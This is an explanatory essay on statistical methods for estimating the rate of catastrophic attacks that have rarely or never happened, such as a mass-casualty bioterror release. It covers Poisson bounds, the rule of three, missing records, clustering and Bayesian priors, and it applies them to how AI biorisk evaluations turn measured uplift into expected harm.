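# Estimating attempt rates for catastrophic attacks that have rarely or never occurred

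## What an attempt rate is and why risk estimates need one

An attempt rate is the expected number of times per year that someone makes a sustained, real-world effort to carry out an attack of a stated kind. An effort counts even if it fails or is never discovered. Terrorism analysts use these rates to compare threats. The rates now also matter for artificial intelligence. Companies that build large AI models test whether the models could help someone make a weapon, but turning a test result into an estimate of harm requires an estimate of how many people would try.

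For common offences, that figure comes from counting. An analyst of cybercrime, for example, can start from the 859,532 complaints of internet crime that the FBI received in 2024. There is no comparable data for the worst attacks. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, says there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history.

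### The expected-harm formula

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one kind of attack as a product of three terms:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The expected harm per year is λ × s × h, where λ is the attempt rate, s is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm a successful attempt does. The product λs is the attack rate, which is the expected number of successful attacks per year.

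As a hypothetical example, suppose there is one attempt every two years (λ = 0.5), one attempt in 500 succeeds (s = 0.002), and a success kills 100,000 people. The attack rate is then 0.001 per year and the expected harm is 100 deaths per year, although most years would have no deaths and about one in 1,000 would have 100,000. If an AI system doubles the chance of success, expected deaths rise by 100 per year. If the attempt rate were 0.05, the same doubling would add only 10, even though the test of the AI system would give the same result.

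Such tests measure uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success from using the system. Transformer describes a trial by the nonprofit Active Site in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with an AI model from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Between 5% and 7% of the participants in each group completed the three core tasks, and the AI model made no significant difference. Every participant had agreed to try, and the organisers chose the number of attempts in advance, so the trial could measure how often people succeed at the tasks but not how many people outside it would ever attempt them.

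In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) uses a model with six parameters and ties AI tests to the ones that describe success: whether an attacker could do the laboratory work, whether the attacker could carry out the plan undetected, and whether the result would spread. Righetti rates the available evidence on the share of people who would pursue mass harm as low, adds that national security agencies may hold private data, and connects no AI test to this parameter. Righetti also rates the evidence on laboratory success as low, but further trials can improve it. Anterola and colleagues similarly call the probability of success measurable in principle and the term that AI capability affects most immediately, and they assign no value to the number of attempts in their treatment of biological risk. The AI developer Anthropic has conceded in a system card (the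 safety report it publishes with a model) that it has a limited understanding of the threat actors.

AI could still change λ. More people might try if success looked more likely, and Righetti mentions that AI could make bioterrorism more salient to people who would not otherwise have thought of it. But skill does not imply intent. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, and attacks have stayed rare. Abi Olvera interviewed biosecurity practitioners for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked: Why are Attacks So Rare?*, and they pointed to the choice of weapon as well as the difficulty of making one. An attacker cannot time or aim a contagious disease, and for nearly any practical purpose a gun or a bomb is cheaper and more predictable. If AI also makes those other weapons easier to use, greater skill overall may not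 lead to more biological attempts, and a capability test cannot determine whether it would.

### Attempts, recorded attempts and attacks

The question "How often does this happen?" has several answers because analysts count different things under similar names. The fullest public records of CBRN incidents come from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) summarises START's database of events involving violent non-state actors, which are people and groups acting independently of any government.

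| Category | Count | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts, including undiscovered ones | unknown | – | – |
| Recorded CBRN events, including plots that never reached an attack | 593 | 1990–2024 | Binder |
| Recorded cases of use or attempted use of a CBRN agent | 284 | 1990–2024 | Binder |
| Cases of use or attempted use with known deaths from the agent | 65 | 1990–2024 | Binder |
| Cases of use or attempted use of a biological agent | 28 | 1990–2024 | Binder |

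(Binder prints the share with known deaths as 31.3%, which does not fit; 65 of 284 is 23%.)

The gap between the first two rows matters most for an attempt rate, and nobody knows its size. START's researchers work only from public sources and keep finding old cases they had missed. Of the 541 individuals in a companion database of perpetrators, 187 operated in the United States, which Binder attributes mainly to the openness of American courts. Binder also counts 32 plots that the plotters abandoned, 12 of which turned into plots with conventional weapons, and suggests that many more successful bombers and gunmen may have considered a CBRN attack first without anyone finding out. Those would be missing attempts if the interest went beyond idle consideration. However, START's criteria also include threats of violence, and a threat with no sustained effort behind it is not an attempt in the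 sense used here. The true number of attempts could therefore be higher or lower than 593.

For biological weapons alone, the rate depends a good deal on the definition used. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found 123 events involving biological agents in an earlier edition of the START database, covering 1990 to 2020, or about four a year. Binder's 28 cases of use or attempted use come to 0.8 a year. Both figures include toxins, which are poisons made by living organisms and cannot spread from person to person. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports earlier estimates of between 0.35 and 3.5 incidents a year, many of them hoaxes or threats, and uses one a year in its own calculations. Using any of these rates in the expected-harm formula with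 a harm of a million deaths would be a serious mistake, because almost none of the incidents counted were attempts to kill on that scale.

### An attack with a count of zero

The attempt rate that matters is therefore the rate for a specified kind of attack. The example used from here on is a non-state actor deliberately releasing an agent that spreads from person to person, in a release that kills at least 10,000 people. Righetti uses a similar threshold, defining an epidemic as more than 10,000 deaths from a transmissible pathogen within three years.

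No such attack appears in the record. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, searched the Global Terrorism Database for every attack with a biological weapon from the start of 1970 to the end of 2019. They found 33, which together caused 9 deaths and 806 injuries. None of them could have killed 10,000 people, or even the more than 50 that California's AI safety law uses as its threshold for a catastrophic risk. *Going Viral*, an article in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, counts 38 biological cases in the same database over the same years, out of more than 200,000 terrorist events. It also says there is no known evidence of a successful mass-casualty attack with a contagious agent. Binder, who also covers the years since 2019, records no biological attack or attempted attack after 2011 with anything except a toxin.

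The review period is exactly 50 years, so T = 50 is a convenient value for the exposure, the time in which an attack could have happened but did not.

Two historical cases come close to the definition but fall outside it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite an outbreak in China that killed an estimated 30,000 people after a Japanese biological attack during the Second World War, but a state carried out that attack, and it predates the period. Righetti lists the 1977 "Russian flu" as a possible accidental release, which would not be an attack. A harder problem is that a deliberate release could be mistaken for a natural outbreak. Nobody could overlook 10,000 deaths, but investigators could misjudge their cause, and the count of zero is correct only if no attack was misclassified this way.

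The zero is a count of successes. The Global Terrorism Database is a poor guide to the number of attempts because its compilers leave out threats, conspiracies and planning. As *Terrorist Attacks Against COVID-19-Related Targets during the Pandemic Year 2020* puts it, the perpetrators had to be "out the door". Some people have tried something of this kind. Millett and Snyder-Beattie name the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which sought biological weapons with the aim of human extinction, and R.I.S.E., a group in 1970s Chicago that hoped to destroy most of humanity. It is debatable whether either effort was an attempt at this particular attack. The number of attempts over the 50 years is small and disputed, but it is probably not zero.

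### The Poisson model of rare events

Estimating a rate from a count requires an assumption about how events arrive in time. The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which assumes that the rate λ is constant over the period and that events are independent, so one attempt does not change how likely the next one is.

The main formula follows from repeated multiplication. Take a rate of 0.02 per year, or one event every 50 years on average. The chance of getting through a single year without an event is roughly 0.98. Because the years are independent, the chance of getting through 50 of them is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, which is 0.364. Working in months gives a slightly better answer, 0.3676. As the slices of time shrink further, the result settles at exp(−1), or 0.3679, where exp is the exponential function. In general:

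probability of no events in T years = exp(−λT)

With T = 1, the chance of at least one event in a year is 1 − exp(−λ). For small rates this is almost equal to λ, so a rate of 0.02 per year gives a chance of 1.98%. As the rate grows, the chance falls further below λ because it can never exceed 100%. A rate of 2 per year, for example, gives a chance of 86%.

If attempts follow a Poisson model with rate λ, and each succeeds with probability s independently of the others, then successful attacks also follow a Poisson model, with rate λs.

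Real CBRN incidents fit the Poisson model's assumptions of independence and a constant rate badly. Binder finds that most of the peaks in attacks come from a few campaigns, which means the events are not independent. These campaigns were Aum Shinrikyo's in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq's in 2007, and the Islamic State's from 2014 to 2017. In 1998 the Chinese authorities attributed 22 events to a single group. The rate has not been constant either, as the number of events has drifted downwards since about 2000. Nobody can check the assumptions for the 10,000-death attack, because there are no dates to examine. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also warn that historical rates leave out future technological change, which they regard as the primary source of the risk. The Poisson model is still a useful baseline because it makes the consequences of a given rate easy to work out, and one can then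 ask how far a changing rate would alter them.

### Why a count of zero is not a rate of zero

An event with a low rate will usually not happen in any given 50 years. The table shows the probability of no attacks in 50 years for a range of possible attack rates.

| Attack rate per year (λs) | Average gap between attacks | Chance of no attack in 50 years | Chance of at least one attack next year |
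|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 8.2% | 4.9% |
| 0.02 | 50 years | 37% | 2.0% |
| 0.01 | 100 years | 61% | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 95% | 0.1% |

The absence of any attack so far is hard to reconcile with a rate of one per decade. It is consistent with a rate of one per century, at which a record with no attacks would be more likely than not. A rate of one per thousand years fits better still, and a rate of exactly zero fits perfectly, but this doesn't prove that the rate is zero, since rates close to zero fit almost as well. The differences among the rates that fit the record are large in practice. If an attack killed a million people, a rate of 0.01 per year would mean 10,000 expected deaths a year, and a rate of 0.001 would mean 1,000.

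The record is even less informative about attempts. One world might have an attempt every year and a success rate of 1 in 1,000, while another has an attempt every hundred years and a success rate of 1 in 10. The attack rate is 0.001 per year in both, and both have a 95% chance of going 50 years without an attack. If an AI system added ten percentage points to the chance of success, the attack rate would rise to 0.101 in the first world, about one attack every ten years, and to 0.002 in the second, one every 500 years. The first world would then face about fifty times as many attacks as the second, even though their past attack records and the AI system's test results could be identical.

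Researchers can use six kinds of evidence to narrow down the attempt rate. The first is the empty historical record, which gives an upper bound through a shortcut called the rule of three. The second is the set of prior assumptions an analyst brings to that record. The others are attacks with other weapons, precursor events such as attempts to acquire a weapon, the sizes of ordinary terrorist attacks, and expert forecasts.

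## What an empty record rules out

An empty record can rule out high attack rates, but it cannot establish the actual rate. Going 50 years without an attack would take a great deal of luck if the rate were 0.1 per year, but no special luck if it were 0.02. The highest rate that still fits the record reasonably well lies between these two, and its exact value depends on how much luck an analyst will accept.

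### The rule of three

The conventional limit is a chance of 5%. To find the matching rate, set the Poisson probability of no events equal to 0.05:

exp(−λT) = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives λT = 2.996, and therefore

λ = 2.996/T, or roughly 3/T

This is the rule of three. With T = 50, the bound is 0.06 per year, or one event about every 17 years. At any higher rate, a 50-year record would be empty less than one time in 20. The record counts successful attacks, so λ is the rate of those, and bounding the rate of attempts takes further steps.

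Analysts can choose a threshold other than 5%. *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on estimating how many records in a database match a search, uses 10%. If 1% of the records matched, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no match only about once in 23,000 tries, so an empty sample effectively rules out a match rate of 1%. The paper sets its ceiling at the match rate that would leave a sample empty 10% of the time, which is 2.303/n for a sample of n records. A more cautious analyst might use a 1% threshold, which gives a ceiling of 4.61/T.

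The same method works when the record is not quite empty. After one event, the bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing one event or none is 5%:

exp(−λT) × (1 + λT) = 0.05

The solution is λ = 4.74/T. *Statistics* (2026), a reference chapter for particle physicists, tabulates the 90% and 95% bounds for up to ten events and gives a formula for any other level. Over 50 years the bounds per year are:

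| Events in 50 years | 90% bound | 95% bound | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30/T = 0.046 | 3.00/T = 0.060 | 4.61/T = 0.092 |
| 1 | 3.89/T = 0.078 | 4.74/T = 0.095 | 6.64/T = 0.133 |
| 2 | 5.32/T = 0.106 | 6.30/T = 0.126 | 8.41/T = 0.168 |

A single attack would raise the 95% bound by a little over half. With no attacks, moving from 90% to 99% confidence doubles the bound, so a bound means little unless the analyst states its confidence level.

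### What the 95% refers to

*Statistics* explains that the 95% describes the method and has no meaning for one particular interval, so the result does not give a 95% probability that the attack rate is below 0.06 per year. Suppose many worlds all have a true rate of 0.1 per year, and an analyst in each one calculates a bound from a 50-year record. In 0.7% of them the record is empty and the analyst reports a bound of 0.06. In another 3.4% there has been one attack and the analyst reports 0.095. Both bounds are too low. In the remaining 96% there have been at least two attacks, and the analyst correctly reports a bound above 0.1. Whatever the true rate is, the method fails in at most 5% of worlds. If the true rate is 0.01 it never fails, because 0.06 is the lowest bound it can produce from 50 years.

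Estimating how probable different rates are requires a prior as well as a record, although one common prior happens to give the same 0.06.

The bound is the highest rate the record allows, not a best guess, and every lower rate fits the record better. For an attack that kills a million people, entering the bound of 0.06 in the expected-harm formula gives an upper limit of 60,000 expected deaths a year.

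### A rule from medicine

Doctors have the same problem when a treatment has not yet harmed anyone. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule's origin is unknown and it was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975. Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave its best-known statement in 1983, in an article on whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues brought it to surgeons' attention in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were claiming zero mortality for new keyhole operations.

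In the medical version, n patients take the place of T years. If each patient runs the same risk, the chance that all n escape is (1 − risk)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives a maximum risk of about 3/n. The approximation is good for more than 30 patients and tolerable below that. For 20 patients, the rule gives 15% and the exact answer is 14%. Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limits ran from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100. Since every series had a count of zero, the limits differed only because the number of patients did. A high limit from a small series means that there was less evidence about the surgeons, not that they were more dangerous.

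Drug regulators still use the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make an unobserved side effect seem more frequent than it is. This happens when someone treats the upper bound as an estimate of the frequency. Anyone who enters 0.06 into a risk model as the attack rate makes the same mistake.

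The rule of three also assumes that the analyst chose the event before looking at the record. People who study catastrophic attacks often go through a list of feared attacks, see which have never happened, and then ask how likely those are. Suppose ten kinds of attack each have a true rate just above 0.06 per year. Each has about a 5% chance of being absent from a 50-year record, so the chance that at least one is absent is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An analyst who applies the rule to whichever kinds are absent will set at least one bound too low in about 40% of cases, instead of 5%.

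Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study bounds that hold for all the unseen outcomes at once. The simplest replaces ln(1/α)/n with ln(M/α)/n, where M is the number of possible outcomes, n is the number of observations and α is the accepted chance of error. With 50 yearly observations and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.106 per year for ten kinds of attack and 0.152 for a hundred. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of M. However, Colombi and colleagues prove that if the list of possible outcomes is infinite, no formula that uses only n and α can give a valid bound. A valid bound then requires using the pattern of the outcomes that did occur and assuming that the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to a finite total.

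The 10,000-death attack was arguably chosen after the fact, since people worry about it knowing that it has not happened. If it was chosen from a list of ten, the upper bound on its rate is 0.11 rather than 0.06. If the analyst fixed a list in advance and nothing on it occurred, no such adjustment is needed, because the whole list can count as one kind of event with a combined rate of at most 0.06.

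### The choice of window and unit

The bound is inversely proportional to the length of the record. For the same true rate, a 25-year record gives a bound of 0.12 per year, a 50-year record gives 0.06 and an 80-year record gives 0.0375.

Each window is defensible. The 50-year window starts in 1970 only because the database that Tin and colleagues searched starts then. An 80-year window would start around the end of the Second World War. No comparable database covers the additional decades, but an attack that killed 10,000 people would probably appear in other records. Someone who thinks the groups, motives and technology of the 1970s have little bearing on the present might prefer a 25-year window and accept an upper bound twice as high as the 50-year one.

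Exposure only includes time in which the event could have happened. A window of 1,000 years would lower the bound to 0.003, but most of those years passed before anyone knew that microbes cause disease. Choosing the starting date by looking for a gap is also a mistake. If an analyst counted state attacks too, such as the wartime one on China, and then started the window in 1946, the record would be empty because of that choice and the 95% guarantee would no longer hold.

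Measuring exposure in months instead of years doesn't change the bound. Fifty years are 600 months, so the bound is 0.005 per month, which is still 0.06 per year. Switching to person-years does matter, because the population has grown. If world population rose steadily from 4 billion to 8 billion over the 50 years, which roughly matches recent history, the average was 6 billion and the exposure was 300 billion person-years. The bound is then one attack per 100 billion person-years.

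The person-year bound allows the same total as the calendar-year bound, three expected attacks over the 50 years, but spreads them differently over time. Its annual rate rises from 0.04, when there are 4 billion people, to 0.08, when there are 8 billion. In a forecast for a world of 10 billion, it would give 0.10, while the calendar-year bound would still give 0.06.

Person-years are the better unit if each person is about equally likely to attempt an attack, so that doubling the population doubles the attempts. The record of CBRN incidents gives little support for this assumption, since Binder's counts drifted downwards after about 2000 while the population kept growing. It makes sense to calculate the rate in both units and treat the difference as part of the uncertainty.

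### Attempts missing from the record

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any study that found no adverse events how many patients the researchers followed and for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for adverse events. The first question corresponds to the choice of exposure, but the thoroughness of the search is the bigger problem for attempted attacks.

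Suppose that each attempt has a probability p of entering the record, independently of the others. Recorded attempts then follow a Poisson model with rate pλ. An empty record bounds this product at 3/T, and dividing by p gives

λ ≤ 3/(pT)

Physicists make the same correction when a detector misses some particles. *Statistics* gives the expected count as the product of the rate, the detection efficiency and the exposure. Fifty years with no recorded attempts give an upper bound of 0.12 attempts per year if half of all attempts enter the record, and 0.6 if only one in ten does.

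Nobody knows p for attempts at a biological catastrophe, but researchers have measured it for ordinary terrorism. Many plots never become attacks because the police intervene or the plan falls apart, which *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism* calls "plot attrition". The Global Terrorism Database leaves out such plots, although it does include attacks that failed. *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023) covers launched attacks in Western Europe as well as plots that counterterrorism agencies foiled there. Counting only the launched attacks would miss 58.2% of this activity, so p is about 0.42. With that value, the bound from 50 empty years would be 0.14. The launched attacks suggest a trend towards small attacks by individuals, but the foiled plots show that networks kept planning large ones. A list of launched attacks may therefore be least complete for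 the large attacks that matter most here.

Records also omit some attacks that were launched. *Peering through the Kaleidoscope* (Behlendorf, Belur and Kumar, 2016) compares police records of Maoist attacks in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh between 2005 and 2009 with three databases that researchers and officials compile from news reports. It applies one definition of terrorism to all four sources and matches the attacks case by case. The last column of the table shows the bound that 50 empty years would give if p were the share of all attacks that each database captured.

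| Database | Of 806 attacks in police records | Of 309 fatal attacks | Of 11 attacks with three or more deaths | Bound per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide Incident Tracking System | 256 (32%) | 160 (52%) | 11 | 0.19 |
| South Asia Terrorism Portal | 174 (22%) | 123 (40%) | 11 | 0.28 |
| Global Terrorism Database | 19 (2%) | 12 (4%) | 5 | 2.5 |

The police records were also incomplete. They had no match for between 9% and 13% of the attacks in each news-based database, so the true shares are probably somewhat lower. A rural insurgency in India is also difficult to cover for databases that depend on national and international news, so 2% is not a fair estimate of the share of attacks the Global Terrorism Database captures worldwide.

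Coverage rises steeply with the number of deaths. Two of the databases recorded every attack that killed three or more people. For an attack that kills 10,000, p must be very close to 1, apart from the possibility that investigators mistake it for a natural outbreak. The bound of 0.06 on the attack rate therefore needs little correction. But a failed attempt at such an attack may kill nobody and never reach the news, so a bound on the attempt rate could need a very large correction.

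If the record shows only successes, the empty record bounds the product of the attempt rate and the success probability:

λs ≤ 3/T

Dividing by s gives the highest attempt rate that fits 50 years without an attack.

| Success probability s | Highest attempt rate per year | Attempts over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.06 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 30 |
| 1% | 6 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 60 | 3,000 |

If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the record is consistent with up to six attempts a year, or 300 since 1970. Few people would believe there have been that many attempts to cause a catastrophic epidemic. Binder has only 28 biological cases, and most of the agents on record could not have caused such an epidemic. But this doubt is based on evidence about attempts, and the absence of successful attacks would not justify it.

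Even an incomplete record of attempts can therefore be more informative than a complete record of attacks. Suppose that both Aum Shinrikyo and R.I.S.E. count as attempts at the 10,000-death attack, which is debatable, and that nobody has recorded any others. Two attempts in 50 years give a 95% upper bound of 0.126 per year if the record is complete, 0.25 if it contains half of all attempts and 1.3 if it contains a tenth. With a success probability of 1%, the absence of attacks gives a bound of six per year, so the recorded attempts give a tighter bound as long as the record contains more than about 2% of attempts. A count above zero also provides a lower bound. For two events, the 95% lower bound is 0.355/T, or 0.007 attempts per year (one every 140 years).

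### Clusters and drift

The rule of three relies on the Poisson assumptions of independence and a constant rate. When events cluster, its upper bound is too low. Suppose attacks come in campaigns of five on average. A long-run rate of 0.06 attacks per year then means 0.012 campaigns per year, and the chance that no campaign starts in 50 years is exp(−0.6), or 55%. That chance would be 5% if attacks were independent, as the rule of three assumes. The upper bound of 0.06 per year therefore applies to campaigns, and the bound on attacks is five times as high, at 0.3 per year.

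Ordinary terrorist attacks cluster. *Self-exciting hurdle models for terrorist activity* (2012) examines 250 attacks in Indonesia that fell on 158 of 2,557 days. If the attacks had been independent and their rate constant, they would have fallen on about 238 different days. The paper's model is self-exciting, which means that each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) sets out the simplest version, which has three parameters: a background rate, the size of the increase after an attack and the speed at which the increase fades. A record with no attacks contains information only about the background rate, because the other two parameters describe what follows an attack. For 10,000-death attacks, any estimate of the size of a possible campaign therefore has to come from judgement or from data on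 other weapons.

A rising rate causes a similar error, because the rule bounds the average over the window and the current rate is above that average. If the rate rose linearly from zero to its present level over the 50 years, the average is half the present level, so the bound on the present level is 0.12 attacks per year. If the rate doubled every ten years, the bound is 0.21. If a new technology suddenly changed the rate two years ago, only those two years are evidence about the new rate, and two years without an attack rule out only rates above 1.5 per year. The same problem limits what the historical record can show about how AI has affected the risk.

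A falling rate has the opposite effect and makes the bound too loose. In Andhra Pradesh the police recorded 451 attacks in 2005 and 48 in 2009, so the five-year average of 161 was more than three times the final level. Over the same years, the number of these attacks in the Global Terrorism Database rose from 4 to 7, an increase that Behlendorf and colleagues link to a change in how its compilers collected data. An analyst with only that database would have seen a growing threat while the real number of attacks fell by almost 90%. The 2019 review reports that the parameters of a model fitted to the Provisional IRA's attacks also changed significantly between five phases of its campaign. Analysts cannot detect such shifts for events that have never happened, so at best they can calculate the bound under several assumed trends.

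### A best guess instead of a ceiling

Risk estimates multiply several uncertain numbers. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, object that using an upper bound for each number compounds the pessimism beyond the 5% that each bound allows for.

Suppose an analyst finds no attempts in 50 years and no successes in 30 independent practice trials of a similar task. The rule of three gives upper bounds of 0.06 attempts per year and a 10% success probability, which multiply to 0.006 successful attacks per year. But if both values were at their bounds, the chance of finding both records empty would be 5% of 5%, or 1 in 400. To keep that chance at 5% or more, the expected number of attempts in 50 years plus the expected number of successes in 30 trials must total no more than three. The product is largest when the three is split equally, which gives 0.03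 attempts per year, a 5% success probability and 0.0015 successful attacks per year. Multiplying the separate bounds therefore overstated the upper limit by a factor of four, and including a third factor bounded in the same way would increase the overstatement. Winkler, Smith and Fryback likewise warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in later calculations.

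Upper bounds also distort comparisons. If one weapon has no recorded attempts in 50 years and another has none in 25, the upper bound on the second weapon's attempt rate is twice as high. A government that ranked threats by their upper bounds would put those with the shortest records at the top, whether or not they were dangerous.

Quigley and colleagues propose estimating the probability of an event per trial as 2/(5n) when n trials have produced no events. Once events have occurred, the estimate is the number of events divided by n. The formula approximates a method from *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events* (Quigley and Revie, 2011), which argues that three standard approaches to zero-event data are too pessimistic. Both the rule of three and this method start from the probability that a new sample of the same size would contain more events than the old one. The rule of three sets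 this probability at 95%, while Quigley and Revie choose the value that minimizes the largest expected error. With no events, 2/(5n) corresponds to a probability of about 33%.

For a 50-year record with no attacks, the estimate is 0.008 attacks per year, or one every 125 years. This is less than a seventh of the 95% bound of 0.06. At the estimated rate, a 50-year record would be empty 67% of the time. The estimate is a much more sensible single value to use in the expected-harm formula than the bound.

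A point estimate given without a range can hide how weak the evidence is. In one illustration, a national audit puts the risk of an avoidable death from sepsis at 0.01, and a hospital that has changed its procedures sees none in 50 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.06, which is too high to show any improvement. The point estimate is 0.008, which is presented as suggesting that the changes reduced the risk. But if the risk were still 0.01, the hospital would have had a 61% chance of seeing no avoidable deaths, so the evidence for an improvement is very weak.

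The estimate also has all the problems of the record it is based on. Shortening the window to 25 years doubles it to 0.016, the same corrections for clustering and drift apply, and it covers attacks rather than attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attack rate of 0.008 per year implies 0.8 attempts per year, and at 10% it implies 0.08.

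## How prior assumptions shape the estimate

For 50 years without an attack, the rule of three gives a ceiling of 0.06 attacks per year and Quigley and Revie's method gives an estimate of 0.008. Neither formula takes into account what the analyst already believed about the rate, but Bayesian statistics does. The analyst writes down a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates, and combines it with the record to get a posterior. *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies* (Semkow, 2023) found no acceptable treatment of a zero count in classical statistics and concluded that the problem needs a Bayesian one. The drawback is that the estimate then depends mostly on the prior. An empty record provides no evidence that the rate is above zero, so all such evidence has to come from the prior, as *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*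 (Kerman, 2011) points out.

### Updating a rate

The convenient prior for a Poisson rate is the gamma distribution, written Gamma(a, b). It makes the probability density of a rate λ proportional to

λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ)

and its mean is a/b. The chance of seeing y events in T years is proportional to λ^y × exp(−λT). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which only means adding the exponents:

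λ^(a+y−1) × exp(−(b+T)λ)

The result is another gamma distribution, Gamma(a + y, b + T), and its mean is

(a + y)/(b + T)

The prior acts like an earlier record of *a* events in *b* years, which the analyst adds to the real record. If *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 50, the prior mean is 0.01 attacks per year. After 50 years without an attack, the posterior mean is 0.5/100, or 0.005. With one attack in those 50 years, it would be 1.5/100, or 0.015.

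When the data are a fixed number of trials instead of a stretch of time, a beta distribution can be used as the prior in the same way. A Beta(a, b) prior for a probability, followed by r events in n trials, gives a Beta(a + r, b + n − r) posterior with mean (a + r)/(a + b + n), where b is the number of imaginary trials without an event.

### Default priors and an empty record

Analysts who want to keep their own opinions out of the result use a noninformative prior. The common ones for a Poisson rate all have b = 0 and differ only in a. The uniform prior (a = 1) treats all rates as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior (a = 0.5) comes from a rule Harold Jeffreys designed to give the same answer whether an analyst works with the rate or a transformation of it, such as its logarithm.

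Kerman proposes a = 1/3 because the true rate is then almost equally likely to be above or below the observed frequency, provided at least one event has occurred. After a single event, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds the observed frequency is 74% with the uniform prior, 57% with the Jeffreys prior and 51% with Kerman's prior.

The table gives estimates of the attack rate after 50 years without an attack. It includes a prior with a = 0.1 to show what happens as a approaches zero.

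| Prior | Posterior mean | Posterior median | 95% point | Chance that the rate is below 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Gamma(1, 0) | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.060 | 63% |
| Jeffreys, Gamma(0.5, 0) | 0.010 | 0.0045 | 0.038 | 84% |
| Kerman, Gamma(1/3, 0) | 0.0067 | 0.0019 | 0.029 | 90% |
| Gamma(0.1, 0) | 0.0020 | 0.00001 | 0.012 | 98% |
| Gamma(0, 0) | none | none | none | none |

The uniform prior gives the same 0.06 as the rule of three, but anyone who accepts the prior can read this figure as a 95% probability that the rate is lower. Quigley and Revie's 0.008 equals the mean that a prior with a = 0.4 would give.

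Statisticians regard the first three priors as adding little information, yet the means they give differ by a factor of three. Setting a = 0 gives no usable answer, because the posterior density rises so steeply near zero that the area under it is infinite. Values of a slightly above zero give an answer, but the analyst can make it as low as they like by choosing a smaller a. Kerman notes that some analysts use priors such as Gamma(0.01, 0.01), believing them to be uninformative. After 50 years without an attack, Gamma(0.01, 0.01) gives a mean of 0.0002 attacks per year, or one every 5,000 years. The uniform prior gives a mean 100 times as high from the same record, so the difference is due entirely to the choice of prior.

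Kerman accepts that with zero events the percentiles are essentially arbitrary unless the analyst considers the prior somewhat informative. Kerman will say almost nothing objective beyond that the rate is probably below 1/T, which is 0.02 here.

The choice of default prior matters much less once a few attempts have been recorded. If Aum Shinrikyo and R.I.S.E. both count as attempts and the record of attempts is complete, then y = 2, and the posterior mean for the attempt rate is 0.06 per year with the uniform prior, 0.05 with the Jeffreys prior and 0.047 with Kerman's. Even a = 0 gives a usable estimate of 0.04. These estimates differ by a factor of at most 1.5, which is much less than the uncertainty about how many attempts went unrecorded.

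### Laplace's rule and the unit of time

The uniform prior goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used it in the eighteenth century to work out the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. His rule of succession states that after S successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next trial is

(S + 1)/(n + 2)

as if there had been one additional success and one additional failure. Fifty years without an attack give 1/52, or 1.9%, for the next year.

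Using a year as the trial is an arbitrary choice, however, and the estimate depends on the unit. If the 50 years count as five decades, the rule gives a 1/7 (14.3%) chance of an attack in the next decade. If they count as 50 separate years, applying the rule to each of the next ten years in turn gives 16.4% for the decade. The gap widens with longer units. Counting the 50 years as one trial gives a 33% chance of an attack in the next 50 years, while counting them as single years gives 49.5%.

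Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, trace the discrepancy to the two analysts' priors, which differ before either has seen any data. The analyst who works in decades starts with a 50% chance that a decade will pass without an event. The analyst who works in years starts with a 50% chance that the first year will be quiet, then two-thirds for the second if the first was quiet, and so on, which makes the chance of ten quiet years only 1/11.

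To remove the dependence, Sevilla and Erdil look for a prior that stays the same when the unit of time changes. The only one is proportional to 1/λ, which is the gamma prior with a = 0 and b = 0. It fails when there are no events, so they add one virtual success. The chance of no event in the next t years, after T years without one, is then

1/(1 + t/T)

Applying Laplace's original rule to ever shorter time intervals gives the same formula. After 50 years without an attack, it gives a 2.0% chance of one in the next year, 16.7% in the next decade and 50% in the next 50 years. These figures don't depend on the unit used to measure time.

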